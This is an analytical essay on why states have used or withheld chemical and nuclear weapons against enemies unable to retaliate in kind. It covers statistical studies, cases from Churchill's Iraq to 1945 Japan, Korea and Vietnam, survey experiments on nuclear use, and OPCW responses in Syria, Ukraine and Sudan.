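Allison and Herzog (2019) pointed out in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, published in the same journal, that this number was badly wrong. It is the number of cases Morrow and Jo examined, not the number in which anyone used gas. The state committed no violation in 173 of them and only minor violations in three, and another 17 lacked the information for a score. That leaves 29 cases serious enough to meet the threshold Kovačević and colleagues had set.

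Allison and Herzog then checked the 29 and found that six did not belong. Three concerned exploding or expanding bullets, and two concerned germ weapons, including Japan's reported attack on Soviet forces at Nomonhan. The last was a supposed German gas attack on the Soviet Union in 1945, which the historian cited as its source says never happened. The remaining 23 cases come from only four wars:

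| War | Cases of chemical use |
|---|---|
| First World War | 18 |
| Italy–Ethiopia and Japan–China | 3 |
| Iran–Iraq | 2 |

It is almost impossible to tell statistically why the use of gas declined, because there are so few wars and so many of the cases come from the first of them. Support for the ban grew over the century, but masks also improved, armies became more mobile and more states acquired nuclear weapons. Anything that increased after 1918 will correlate with less use of gas. Allison and Herzog suspect that gas had lost its value in most wars between states, and they cite the German and British records as evidence that deterrence also mattered.

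Kovačević and colleagues limited their conclusion to states able to produce chemical weapons, which answers the objection that states may refrain from using gas because they have none. The figure of 222 may have been a mistake in describing the data rather than in the calculation. But they described their measures of the norm's strength as experimental, and a state that owned gas did not necessarily expect to gain from using it. They called for detailed case studies to supplement the statistics, and Allison and Herzog agreed.

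Morrow and Chilton both describe the Gulf War as the last war included in the data. Allison and Herzog were therefore wrong on a smaller point when they objected that the data end in 1990 and so leave that war out.

### Wars that the statistics leave out

The more serious omission is civil and colonial war. Morrow and Jo took their wars from the Correlates of War catalogue, which counts a country as a state only if it had international recognition. Until about 1920, that meant recognition by Britain and France. After that, membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or recognition by any two major powers, was enough. As a result, colonised peoples and rebel movements are mostly missing, so these data cannot be used to test whether the norm protected them less.

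The 23 cases do not include Spain's gas war in the Rif region of Morocco in the 1920s or Egypt's intervention in Yemen in the 1960s. Other European powers knew that Spain was using mustard gas, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy. In Yemen, Egyptian forces used gas while supporting a new republican government against royalist fighters, who had none.

Allison and Herzog therefore compiled their own list of every political actor known to have used chemical weapons first in a conflict between 1900 and 2019. They counted each user once per conflict because decisions to gas different members of an alliance are not independent. They grouped civil wars, insurgencies and counterinsurgencies together, and excluded unverified allegations and attacks by lone individuals. The list includes some non-state users, such as Nakam, a group of Holocaust survivors who tried to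 kill Germans in revenge.

By this count, states rarely used chemical weapons against each other even before the Chemical Weapons Convention, but use within states has continued into this century. Most uses since about 1940 involved attacks on civilians. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS, describes the same shift towards counterinsurgency, assassination and terror.

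The shift does not favour any one explanation of restraint, because rebels and civilians usually have no gas or masks, and the government that attacks them usually gives them no standing.

The pattern also depends on the unit of counting. A list of first users counts Syria's government once for its civil war, but GPPi's *The Specter of Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* reports 349 confirmed incidents in that war. Among pairs of enemy states, 18 of the 23 cases come from the First World War, when the main armies could answer gas with gas, so gas seems to be used mostly in wars between equals. Yet those cases come from only four wars, and three of the four were attacks on countries with little or no gas.

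### What a list of violations cannot show

Even a perfect list of users would not show how much the inability to retaliate matters, because it omits the wars in which a state had gas and left it unused. Selecting cases by their outcome in this way is a form of selection bias. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that states with gas fought 40 wars:

| Enemy | Wars | Gas used | Gas not used |
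|---|---|---|---|
| Could retaliate in kind | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Could not | 30 | 3 | 27 |

Attackers used gas against 3 of the 30 enemies who could not reply with gas (10 per cent) and against none of the 10 who could. That difference could easily be due to chance. If three gas wars fell at random among the 40, all three would involve an enemy without gas about 41 per cent of the time, because most of the enemies had none. A study of only the three gas wars could suggest that helplessness leads to gas attacks, because it would leave out the 27 helpless enemies who were spared.

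After 1918, only three states in these data started gas warfare against another state: Italy, Japan and Iraq. Their cases disprove the idea that joint ratification always protects a weak state, since one clear exception is enough to do so. They do not allow a reliable estimate of how much having no gas adds to a state's danger, or separate that effect from the effect of lacking masks. A better estimate would require knowing, for every war fought by a state with gas, how its enemy could retaliate and whether the state's own commanders saw any advantage in using gas.

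## Strong states that held back when retaliation in kind was unlikely

In a few wars, a strong state had a terrible weapon, some of its leaders wanted to use it, and the enemy could hardly reply with the same weapon. These wars help show whether such weakness is enough to produce a violation. A clear test also requires that commanders expected a real advantage, that none of the enemy's allies could reply on its behalf, and that someone with authority refused to allow the weapon's use. No case fully meets these conditions, but the American debate about gas in 1945 comes close.

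### Churchill and the revolt in Iraq

In 1920 Britain faced a revolt in Iraq, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate. The rebels had no gas and no protection against it. Britain still had gas stocks from the First World War, and its war minister, Winston Churchill, had already argued for using them.

Churchill argued for using gas in a minute of 12 May 1919, a year before the Iraqi revolt. National Churchill Museum's *Churchill's 1919 War Office Memorandum* reproduces the text, in which he complained of "squeamishness about the use of gas" and said he was "strongly in favour of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes". He expected the terror it spread to keep deaths low. The International Churchill Society (2015), a sympathetic source, says that he was writing about rebel tribesmen in north-west India and Mesopotamia (now Iraq), and that nobody proposed using chlorine or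 phosgene, two lethal gases of the First World War.

His wording is less reassuring than this defence suggests. He wrote that it was not necessary to use "only the most deadly" gases, which does not rule them out, and he promised that "most" of the people affected would suffer no serious permanent effects. Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas* reports that he also urged using mustard gas against Afghan tribesmen in 1919, and that the India Office objected. British aircraft did drop gas on six Bolshevik targets during the Russian civil war. Churchill told the House of Commons that the Bolsheviks, who had used captured German gas shells, could hardly complain.

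The historian R. M. Douglas found no evidence in 2009 that Britain also gassed the Iraqis, though many writers have assumed it did. According to Airminded's *A question answered* (2009), a historian's summary of Douglas's article, the only document supporting the claim is a 1921 letter in which an Air Ministry official said the army had used tear gas the year before. Other officials disputed this at the time, the ministry soon withdrew the statement, and inquiries in Iraq found no support for it.

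Churchill twice tried to make gas available in Iraq without consulting the cabinet. In 1920 he authorised the army to use it, but the shells arrived too late. In late 1921, by then colonial secretary, he authorised the transfer of gas bombs to the air force in Iraq. Britain's disarmament negotiations in Washington that winter obliged it to adopt a policy of no first use.

Britain did not use gas in 1920 because delivery was delayed, so that episode is not evidence of restraint. In 1921–22, a bargain among great powers prevented Britain from using gas on people who had no part in the bargain and could not retaliate. Britain may have valued the agreement because those other powers could use gas on Britain, which would be diffuse reciprocity. Douglas also thought that a gas attack in Iraq would have caused a political storm and might have ended Churchill's career. But the air force was already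 suppressing the revolt with ordinary bombs, so Britain gave up little. No treaty in force forbade Britain to use gas in Iraq either, so the case tests restraint in general and a weapons ban only indirectly.

### Gas against Japan in 1945

Two decades later the United States had a stronger military reason to use gas. *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985), by the historian Barton Bernstein, reports that the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, compared with Japan's 7,500. Japan had also lost control of the air and could not have used gas on American troops outside its main islands.

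The Geneva Protocol did not bind the United States. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* describes how the army's Chemical Warfare Service and its allies in Congress, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups stopped the Senate from ratifying it in the 1920s. The main obstacle to using gas was Roosevelt's public promise in 1943 not to use it first.

General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa in early 1945. He later said gas was not used chiefly because the British still feared German gas attacks in Europe. After Germany surrendered on 8 May, several senior Americans pressed for using gas against Japan.

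| Official | Position on gas | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall | Use it on soldiers holding out in the last pockets of resistance | It would save American lives and was no less humane than flamethrowers |
| General Joseph Stilwell | Use it in the invasion of Japan | Nothing bound the United States, and attacking only military targets would avoid the stigma |
| General Douglas MacArthur, Pacific commander | Use any kind | He saw no reason not to |
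| John McCloy, assistant secretary of war | Reconsider the policy | The public might demand gas as casualties rose |
| Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff | Refuse | Roosevelt had ruled out first use |
| Admiral Ernest King, head of the navy | Sceptical earlier in the war | High explosive was more effective, pound for pound |

Leahy's objection was partly moral. In 1944 he had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would violate "every Christian ethic I have ever heard of" and all the known laws of war.

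In June 1945 the army's planners wrote a paper for Marshall in favour of using gas. They expected Japan to retaliate only to a limited extent, mostly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. They also thought they could educate the American public to accept gas. In late 1943 about 75 per cent of Americans had opposed using it first, but by mid-1945 about 40 per cent supported it. *Time* reported that year that military thinkers agreed gas would save Allied lives against cave defences.

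Historians disagree about who stopped the plan. In the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* (2020), Richard Frank writes that Marshall asked President Truman for permission in May and that Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy. American Heritage concludes that Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman. The last important document is a briefing paper for the Potsdam conference in July, which noted that the military chiefs had discussed the matter informally and that only the highest level could decide it. American Heritage's account seems safer to rely on, because it follows the army's papers, while Frank cites no record of the refusal.

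If Frank is right, a president kept his predecessor's promise against the wishes of his leading general, although the enemy could barely retaliate in kind. Otherwise, the proposal stalled among officials who knew that the promise was an obstacle. In a secret army report, officials considered what would happen if the United States staged an incident to justify using gas, and warned that the deception probably would not stay hidden for long. They evidently expected a penalty for openly breaking the promise.

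In both versions, fear of retaliation in kind explains little of the American restraint after May 1945. The case is still a slightly imperfect test, because the navy and air force preferred bombing and blockade, and Marshall argued only that gas would be useful, never that it was necessary. The war ended before the invasion of Japan, which was due in November, and Bernstein thinks Truman might have given way if the war had continued into the winter. Brown (1968), in *Chemical Warfare*, also finds political, military, economic and psychological restraints on American gas policy between 1919 and 1945.

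American planners also considered destroying Japan's rice crop with chemicals, which could have starved millions of people. The air force commander, General Henry Arnold, rejected one such plan because he thought the aircraft would achieve more against other targets. Critics of another plan argued that it would come too late to help the invasion and that the occupying army might need the food. These objections concerned military usefulness and would have stopped the plans even if nobody had objected on moral grounds.

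### Hiroshima and the missing ban

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing at least 110,000 people and possibly as many as 250,000. Japan had no such weapon and could not retaliate in kind, but the bombings broke no specific ban because no treaty mentioned atomic bombs.

Governments had not yet outlawed atomic weapons, so the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki cannot show that states break bans against helpless enemies. They do make a useful comparison with gas, which governments had outlawed. Both cases involve the United States and Japan at nearly the same date, and Japan could not retaliate effectively with either weapon. The United States used the atomic bomb but not gas, though Truman later wrote that the bomb was "far worse than gas or biological warfare" because it killed civilians wholesale.

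The comparison supports the norm account, because the stigma on gas did not extend to a deadlier weapon. Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas but started the atomic programme, and the advisers he left to Truman were used to both policies. Marshall was an exception. At the meeting on 29 May where he argued for gas, he also suggested dropping the first atomic bomb on a naval base and warning civilians before attacking any industrial area. Two days later a committee of senior officials decided that the ideal target was a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

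American leaders also had a military reason to choose the atomic bomb over gas. They hoped the bomb would shock Japan into surrender, whereas they expected gas only to reduce losses in an invasion. This difference could explain their choice even if the stigma against gas had no effect.

### The nuclear monopoly and Korea

Nina Tannenwald, who wrote with Price on the gas taboo, argues that a similar taboo grew up around nuclear weapons after 1945. She defines the taboo as a shared belief that using them first is wrong, which makes leaders reluctant even to weigh the advantages. In her account, it barely existed in 1945, was emerging during the Korean War and was well established by the Vietnam War. Other scholars attribute the same restraint to a shortage of bombs, the enemy's nuclear-armed allies, a lack of good targets and fear of setting a precedent.

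The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. This monopoly is an imperfect test of restraint, because the United States fought no major war in those years and had very few bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. The Soviet Union could not have answered with atomic weapons, but its army could have retaliated by overrunning much of western Europe.

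Truman had moral doubts about the atomic bomb. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, that it was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two months later he told his defence secretary that he would use it if he had to. An airlift kept Berlin supplied, and he never had to decide whether to use the bomb.

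NSC 68, a secret American strategy paper of 1950, considered how people at home and abroad would react if the United States started a war with the Soviet Union. It predicted that Americans would probably rally behind the war, though many would doubt that it was just (Schwartz 2024). It expected proportionately more doubters in other countries, particularly in western Europe. In the worked example's terms, it expected more of the penalty *a* to come from allies than from voters.

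The United States was for a time losing the Korean War, after Chinese troops entered in late 1950 and drove the American-led forces south in a long retreat. Neither China nor North Korea had nuclear weapons, while the United States had about 300. In November Truman said publicly that his government had always considered using the bomb, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington in alarm.

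American officials gave several reasons for not using atomic bombs in Korea. Military planners found few targets that justified one, because enemy troops were moving on foot through mountains and rarely gathered in large numbers. The joint chiefs of staff wanted to save the bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and a disappointing result in Korea might have made the threat of using them less frightening. John Emmerson of the State Department warned that using the bomb on Asians again would turn Asian opinion against the United States. The Soviet Union, China's ally, also had a few atomic bombs by then. In 1953 President Eisenhower, who was more willing than Truman to consider nuclear weapons, worried that Soviet aircraft might attack Japan's poorly defended cities.

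The best evidence for Tannenwald's view is that in March 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. He clearly thought it was limiting what the government could do. But he was constrained by other people's beliefs, and Tannenwald accepts that the early taboo worked largely in this way. Bombs were also scarce, targets were poor and the enemy had a nuclear-armed ally, so the Korean case does not establish whether the taboo alone would have prevented a nuclear attack.

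### What the United States used in Vietnam and what it withheld

By the mid-1960s the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, so scarcity no longer limited their use. North Vietnam and the southern insurgents had none, but their Soviet and Chinese allies did, and American leaders had feared Chinese intervention since the Korean War.

In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, studied whether tactical nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would have little decisive effect on troops dispersed in forests. They also feared retaliation in kind, because the Soviet Union or China could give the insurgents a few nuclear weapons, and American bases and ports would make much better targets. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began planning to use nuclear weapons in case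 his troops could not hold their besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington ordered him to stop.

Tannenwald gives more weight to moral revulsion among officials. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until February 1968, later wrote that he had privately advised both presidents he served never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. Because his advice allowed no exceptions, it looks more like a norm than a calculation about particular targets. But he was thinking mainly of a war with the Soviet Union in Europe, where retaliation would have been devastating. The political scientist T. V. Paul instead describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and encourage others to use the weapon.

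American restraint did not extend to every chemical weapon. Between 1962 and 1971 American forces sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide over South Vietnam to destroy forest cover and crops, and they used large amounts of tear gas, often against people hiding in tunnels and bunkers. The insurgents could not retaliate in kind. The National Interest's *Revealed* notes that Agent Orange, the best-known of these herbicides, had the same active ingredients as chemicals the army had considered dropping on Japan in 1945.

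The American government argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover herbicides or the tear gas that police used at home. Tojo had offered a similar excuse for Japan's irritants. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly rejected the American interpretation by 80 votes to 3. In 1975, with the Vietnam War almost over, President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with some exceptions.

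The United States withheld lethal gas throughout the Vietnam War, even though the tunnels there resembled the Japanese caves for which American generals had once recommended it. The Soviet Union could have supplied gas for retaliation, so fear of retaliation may also explain this restraint. Still, American leaders avoided the weapons that everyone agreed were illegitimate and used the ones whose status was disputed. Their behaviour suggests that a weak enemy tempts states more to use weapons whose prohibition is disputed than weapons that are clearly banned. Tannenwald adds that a taboo on one kind of weapon can make other destructive weapons seem acceptable by comparison.

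### Whether voters would stop a leader

The army planners of 1945 believed they could persuade the public to accept gas. Researchers now use survey experiments to test whether Americans would oppose a nuclear strike on an enemy without nuclear weapons. If they would, a leader who ordered one would face a political penalty at home, even with no reason to fear the enemy.

The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino began this work with *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Their respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike, each expected to kill the same number of civilians. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak and depended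 mostly on their military usefulness.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a July 2015 survey that recreated Truman's dilemma for a representative sample of Americans (Stanford News, 2017). Respondents read that Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, with 20,000 American deaths expected, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. Different groups read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, one that would kill two million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

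According to War on the Rocks, most respondents preferred either attack that killed 100,000 people to the ground war. Almost half preferred the strike that killed two million, Washington Monthly reports. Support was higher when respondents were asked whether they would approve of a strike the president had already ordered. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* puts approval at just over 59 per cent, whether the strike killed 100,000 people or two million. A leader who ordered a strike before explaining it to the public could therefore expect most people to approve.

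In 1945, about 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 35 per cent considered them justified. People may condemn a past attack and still choose a similar one when they imagine American soldiers in danger.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the Iran scenario in 2024 with 2,957 Americans and varied the number of American soldiers who would die in the ground war. The table gives the share who preferred a nuclear strike.

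| Expected American deaths | Strike killing 100,000 Iranians | Strike killing two million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when the strike would save only 100 soldiers, more than 20 per cent preferred it. Support for gas had likewise risen with American casualties in 1945. But about 70 per cent of all choices were for continuing the ground war. Support for the strike was lower than in 2015, even though twice as many American lives were at stake. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, balanced by sex and party, so the two surveys do not show a reliable trend.

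Support for a nuclear strike also depended on the options respondents were given. Some had first chosen between the ground war and the strike that would kill two million people, and 27.6 per cent of them preferred the strike. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40 per cent. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". This resembles Tannenwald's point about taboos, since the option of killing two million people made killing 100,000 look moderate.

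Other experiments identify what might restrain the public. In 2021 Koch and Wells gave respondents vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack, and support for using nuclear weapons fell for both moral and self-interested reasons, according to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* summarises a 2025 article in which Sagan and Valentino tested competing arguments. Counterarguments cancelled out most of them, but the argument that an American strike might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies kept its effect. Legal and moral arguments had much less influence.

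This fear of precedent is a kind of diffuse reciprocity, since the reply would come years later from some state other than the victim.

NSC 68 predicted that foreigners would react worse than Americans to the use of nuclear weapons. Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, describes how he tested this in the United States and India by varying which country carried out the attack. Respondents were no less supportive when an ally or partner attacked than when their own government did, and between 37 and 54 per cent supported the attack. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. A country that attacks a non-nuclear enemy may therefore face less public anger in friendly countries than its leaders fear.

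These surveys are good evidence that the American public would not reliably stop a president from using nuclear weapons on an enemy who could not reply in kind. They are weaker evidence about what presidents would do, because respondents answer in minutes and bear no responsibility for their answers, whereas officials have allies to consult and subordinates who may object. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, argues more broadly that the theory behind this research is flawed in ways that hinder our understanding of non-use. Leaders might also fear things other than public opinion, and in 1945 a majority of the public still seems to have opposed using gas while Marshall was arguing for it.

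In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. President Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation, and some observers feared he was considering a nuclear strike. *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (Davenport, 2026) reports that on 23 April he ruled one out, saying that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon. He spoke as though the rule protected every country, including one that could not retaliate in kind. But he had extended a ceasefire two days earlier, so he did not face the choice posed in the surveys between a nuclear strike and thousands of American deaths.

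## Whether outside powers can punish in the victim's place

A country attacked with nuclear weapons might have an ally that could reply in kind, but that possibility has almost disappeared for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to retaliate with them, and the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023. If a government that has kept or rebuilt chemical weapons still does not use them, the reason must be outside penalties or the norm against their use.

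The convention's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. Its staff answer to an Executive Council of member states and to a yearly conference of all the parties. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a 2019 brief from the European Union's security studies institute, explains that the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so chlorine is legal in industry and illegal in an attack. The convention also forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, which the United States had argued was allowed during the Vietnam War, though police may still use it. Russia now favours a narrower reading, in which the ban covers only the chemicals listed in the convention's annex. That reading would leave out chlorine.

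The great powers already saw little use for gas when they agreed to the convention, so their compliance is weak evidence of restraint. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* makes the same point. The behavior of governments that still thought gas useful is a better test of restraint.

### Syria from 2013 to 2024

Syria built its chemical arsenal from the 1970s to deter Israel. In the civil war that began in 2011, President Bashar al-Assad's forces used it on rebels and civilians who could not retaliate on a similar scale. President Obama warned in August 2012 that chemical weapons were a red line. On 21 August 2013, government forces killed an estimated 1,400 people with sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus.

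The United States threatened air strikes. Syria agreed to join the convention to avert them, under American and Russian pressure, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for making agents. By the end of August 2014, the OPCW had announced the destruction of the most dangerous category.

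Assad secretly kept some weapons and turned to chlorine. CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East*, written before he fell, attributes nearly 350 chlorine attacks to him. GPPi gives almost the same figure, but for all confirmed chemical incidents in the war, so the number for chlorine alone may be lower. CSIS finds that sarin attacks brought swift international condemnation, while Assad could use chlorine repeatedly with relative impunity.

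On 4 April 2017 sarin killed about 80 people in the village of Khan Shaykhun. President Trump ordered a limited missile strike on the airfield the attack had come from. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW linked the sarin to Syria's own production, and that November Russia ended their mandate with a Security Council veto. In April 2018, after another attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons programme.

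Russia has no veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 a special conference tasked the inspectorate with identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The review conference that November failed because members could not agree on how to handle the allegations. In 2021 they voted to suspend Syria's voting rights, a decision that The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on 'Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons'* describes as the latest in a series of steps.

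| Outside response | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Threat of air strikes, 2013 | Syria gave up its declared stock but hid other weapons and began using chlorine |
| Condemnation and inquiries, 2014–17 | Chlorine attacks continued and sarin attacks resumed |
| Missile strike, April 2017 | No more mass killing with sarin, but chlorine attacks continued |
| Strikes on three sites, April 2018 | Few later allegations, though the government was also winning the war |
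| Loss of voting rights, 2021 | Little visible change before Assad fell |

The disarmament deal seems to have reduced Assad's ability to use chemical weapons more than his willingness to use them. The effect of the missile strikes is harder to judge, because he may have stopped using sarin after 2017 either because he feared a heavier attack or because he had little left. Each strike also punished him only once, while chlorine could help his forces repeatedly.

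### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and inspectors then gained access that no penalty had secured. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), then Director-General Fernando Arias said that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the Syrian programme. His staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025 and were working through more than 50,000 pages of documents. They had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had identified in Syria's declarations since 2014.

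Inspectors' work has sometimes gone wrong even when the government cooperated. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders. Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard.

That same month the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that Assad's air force had carried out a chemical attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, when Assad's government no longer existed. It can still help prosecutors, but it came too late to deter the government from attacking again.

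In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). In November the new government announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). These discoveries confirm that the disarmament of 2013–14, the greatest success of outside pressure in Syria, was incomplete.

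### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The OPCW has confirmed much less in Ukraine than governments allege. Its experts visited three times at Ukraine's request and found CS, a tear gas, in several battlefield samples. They have no mandate to say who used it, because the power to name attackers applies only to Syria unless the member states extend it to other countries.

Ukraine therefore ran its own investigation, and in November 2026 it presented a 79-page report blaming Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. Vivdych (2026) writes in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW considers Ukraine's handling of evidence up to its standards, which is not an endorsement of the conclusion. Thirty-five countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy said it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

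The accusations about chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, are more serious and less well established. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it against Ukrainian troops. Russia accuses Ukraine of the same, and the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru dates two alleged attacks to 6 January and 17 April 2026. In March 2026 Arias told the Council that allegations against both sides were still increasing, but CS was the only agent he described as confirmed on the battlefield.

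Both countries could make tear gas, so the ability to retaliate in kind evidently did not prevent its use. The reciprocity account can explain this if neither army expects retaliation with tear gas to do it much harm. Outside penalties were also weak because Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia for the invasion and had few left to threaten over tear gas.

### Sudan and an inspectorate that has to be asked

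The Sudanese army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In May 2025 the United States announced that it had found Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. In June it restricted American exports and government credit to Sudan. The Sudanese government denies the charge.

Most of the public evidence concerns chlorine. France 24 reported two attacks north of Khartoum in September 2024, on the Garri military base and on the al-Jaili oil refinery, which the paramilitaries held. In September 2026 Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) presented the work of a team of former OPCW officials. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), the team interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. Two separately described a military aircraft over the refinery, followed by strange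 smells and breathing trouble among about 20 workers. The team thought the accounts credible, but it could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. If the refinery clinic's records still exist, they might settle part of the question.

The *Washington Post* had published documents a few days earlier that pointed to a stock of 290 chemical munitions. More than two dozen officials, inspectors and other experts told the newspaper the material was credible. But the documents came from Middle Eastern security officials, and governments in the region have taken sides in the war. The experts said that proof would require access to the sites.

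Nobody has yet secured that access for the OPCW. Arias told the Council in March 2026 that his staff could not act on their own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more. In July the United States said Sudan's national committee of inquiry was no substitute for an OPCW investigation, and Sudan rejected the remark, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Within days, Sudan said it would cooperate with the OPCW and had never meant the committee to replace it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

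By late November the inspectorate had got as far as offering Sudan technical help. The inspectorate's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, also asked governments at the conference of states parties to share relevant information, and said that some members had formally asked Sudan for clarification, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Sudan told the conference that its committee had begun checking the allegations and that the country remained committed to the convention, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

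Sudan has meanwhile sat on the Council that is considering its case. On 24 November the conference approved a list of African members for the term beginning in May 2027, and Sudan was not on it. This may be a mild penalty, but it may also be ordinary rotation, since Rwanda lost its seat at the same time.

### Salisbury, Darfur and control of the evidence

Sudan has since been treated more harshly than it was after the 2016 accusations about Darfur, which the OPCW never investigated. The reported victims were Sudanese in both periods, so a hierarchy of victims cannot explain the difference. American interests changed between the two periods. In January 2017 the United States began to lift older sanctions on Sudan in return for cooperation on counterterrorism and other matters, and it had little reason to reopen the subject of Darfur.

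The poisonings of Russians allow a similar comparison. Horschig and Tezcür point out that the expulsions after Salisbury punished Russia for using the nerve agent, whereas the expulsions and later sanctions that followed Alexei Navalny's poisoning in 2020 concerned his imprisonment. Work also continued on a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Horschig and Tezcür somewhat understate the response, because in October 2020 the European Union had sanctioned six Russian officials over the poisoning. In 2021, 55 OPCW members issued a joint statement about the poisoning, according to The Trench's *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

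Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body showed poisoning with epibatidine, a lethal toxin. Fernando Arias, who headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, replied that anyone who kills with a toxin has used a chemical weapon. If the five governments are right, the expulsions of Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack did not stop Russia from poisoning its opponents at home, though they may have made another attack in Britain less likely.

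The attacks differ in who the victims were, but also in who controlled the place where the evidence was.

| Attack | Who controlled the site | What the OPCW did | Main outside penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, 2016 (alleged) | Accused government | No investigation | None |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Victims' host government | Quick investigation at Britain's request | Expulsion of diplomats |
| Syria, 2013–18 | Disputed between the two sides | Confirmed attacks, but often named attackers years later | Air strikes and loss of voting rights |
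| Ukraine, since 2022 | Mostly Ukraine | Confirmed tear gas, with no finding on who used it | Sanctions, added to those for the invasion |
| Sudan, 2024 (alleged) | Disputed between the two sides | No investigation by November 2026 | American sanctions |

Inspectors worked fastest where the victim's government could invite them in, so a slow inquiry may be due to lack of access rather than contempt for the victims. But OPCW members chose the rule that inspectors must wait for a request. The members gave the organization the power to name attackers in Syria despite Russia's opposition. They could do the same for Sudan but had not done so by late November 2026.

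### Whether the ban is eroding

CSIS argues that Syria damaged the ban on chemical weapons well beyond its own borders. Its researchers interviewed 43 people, including officials, inspectors, survivors and Syrian defectors, and ran an exercise in which 23 participants played out a chemical attack and the American response. Most of the experts thought the taboo had probably already weakened in the Middle East. They expected other governments to start with tear gas or industrial chemicals and go further if nobody stopped them.

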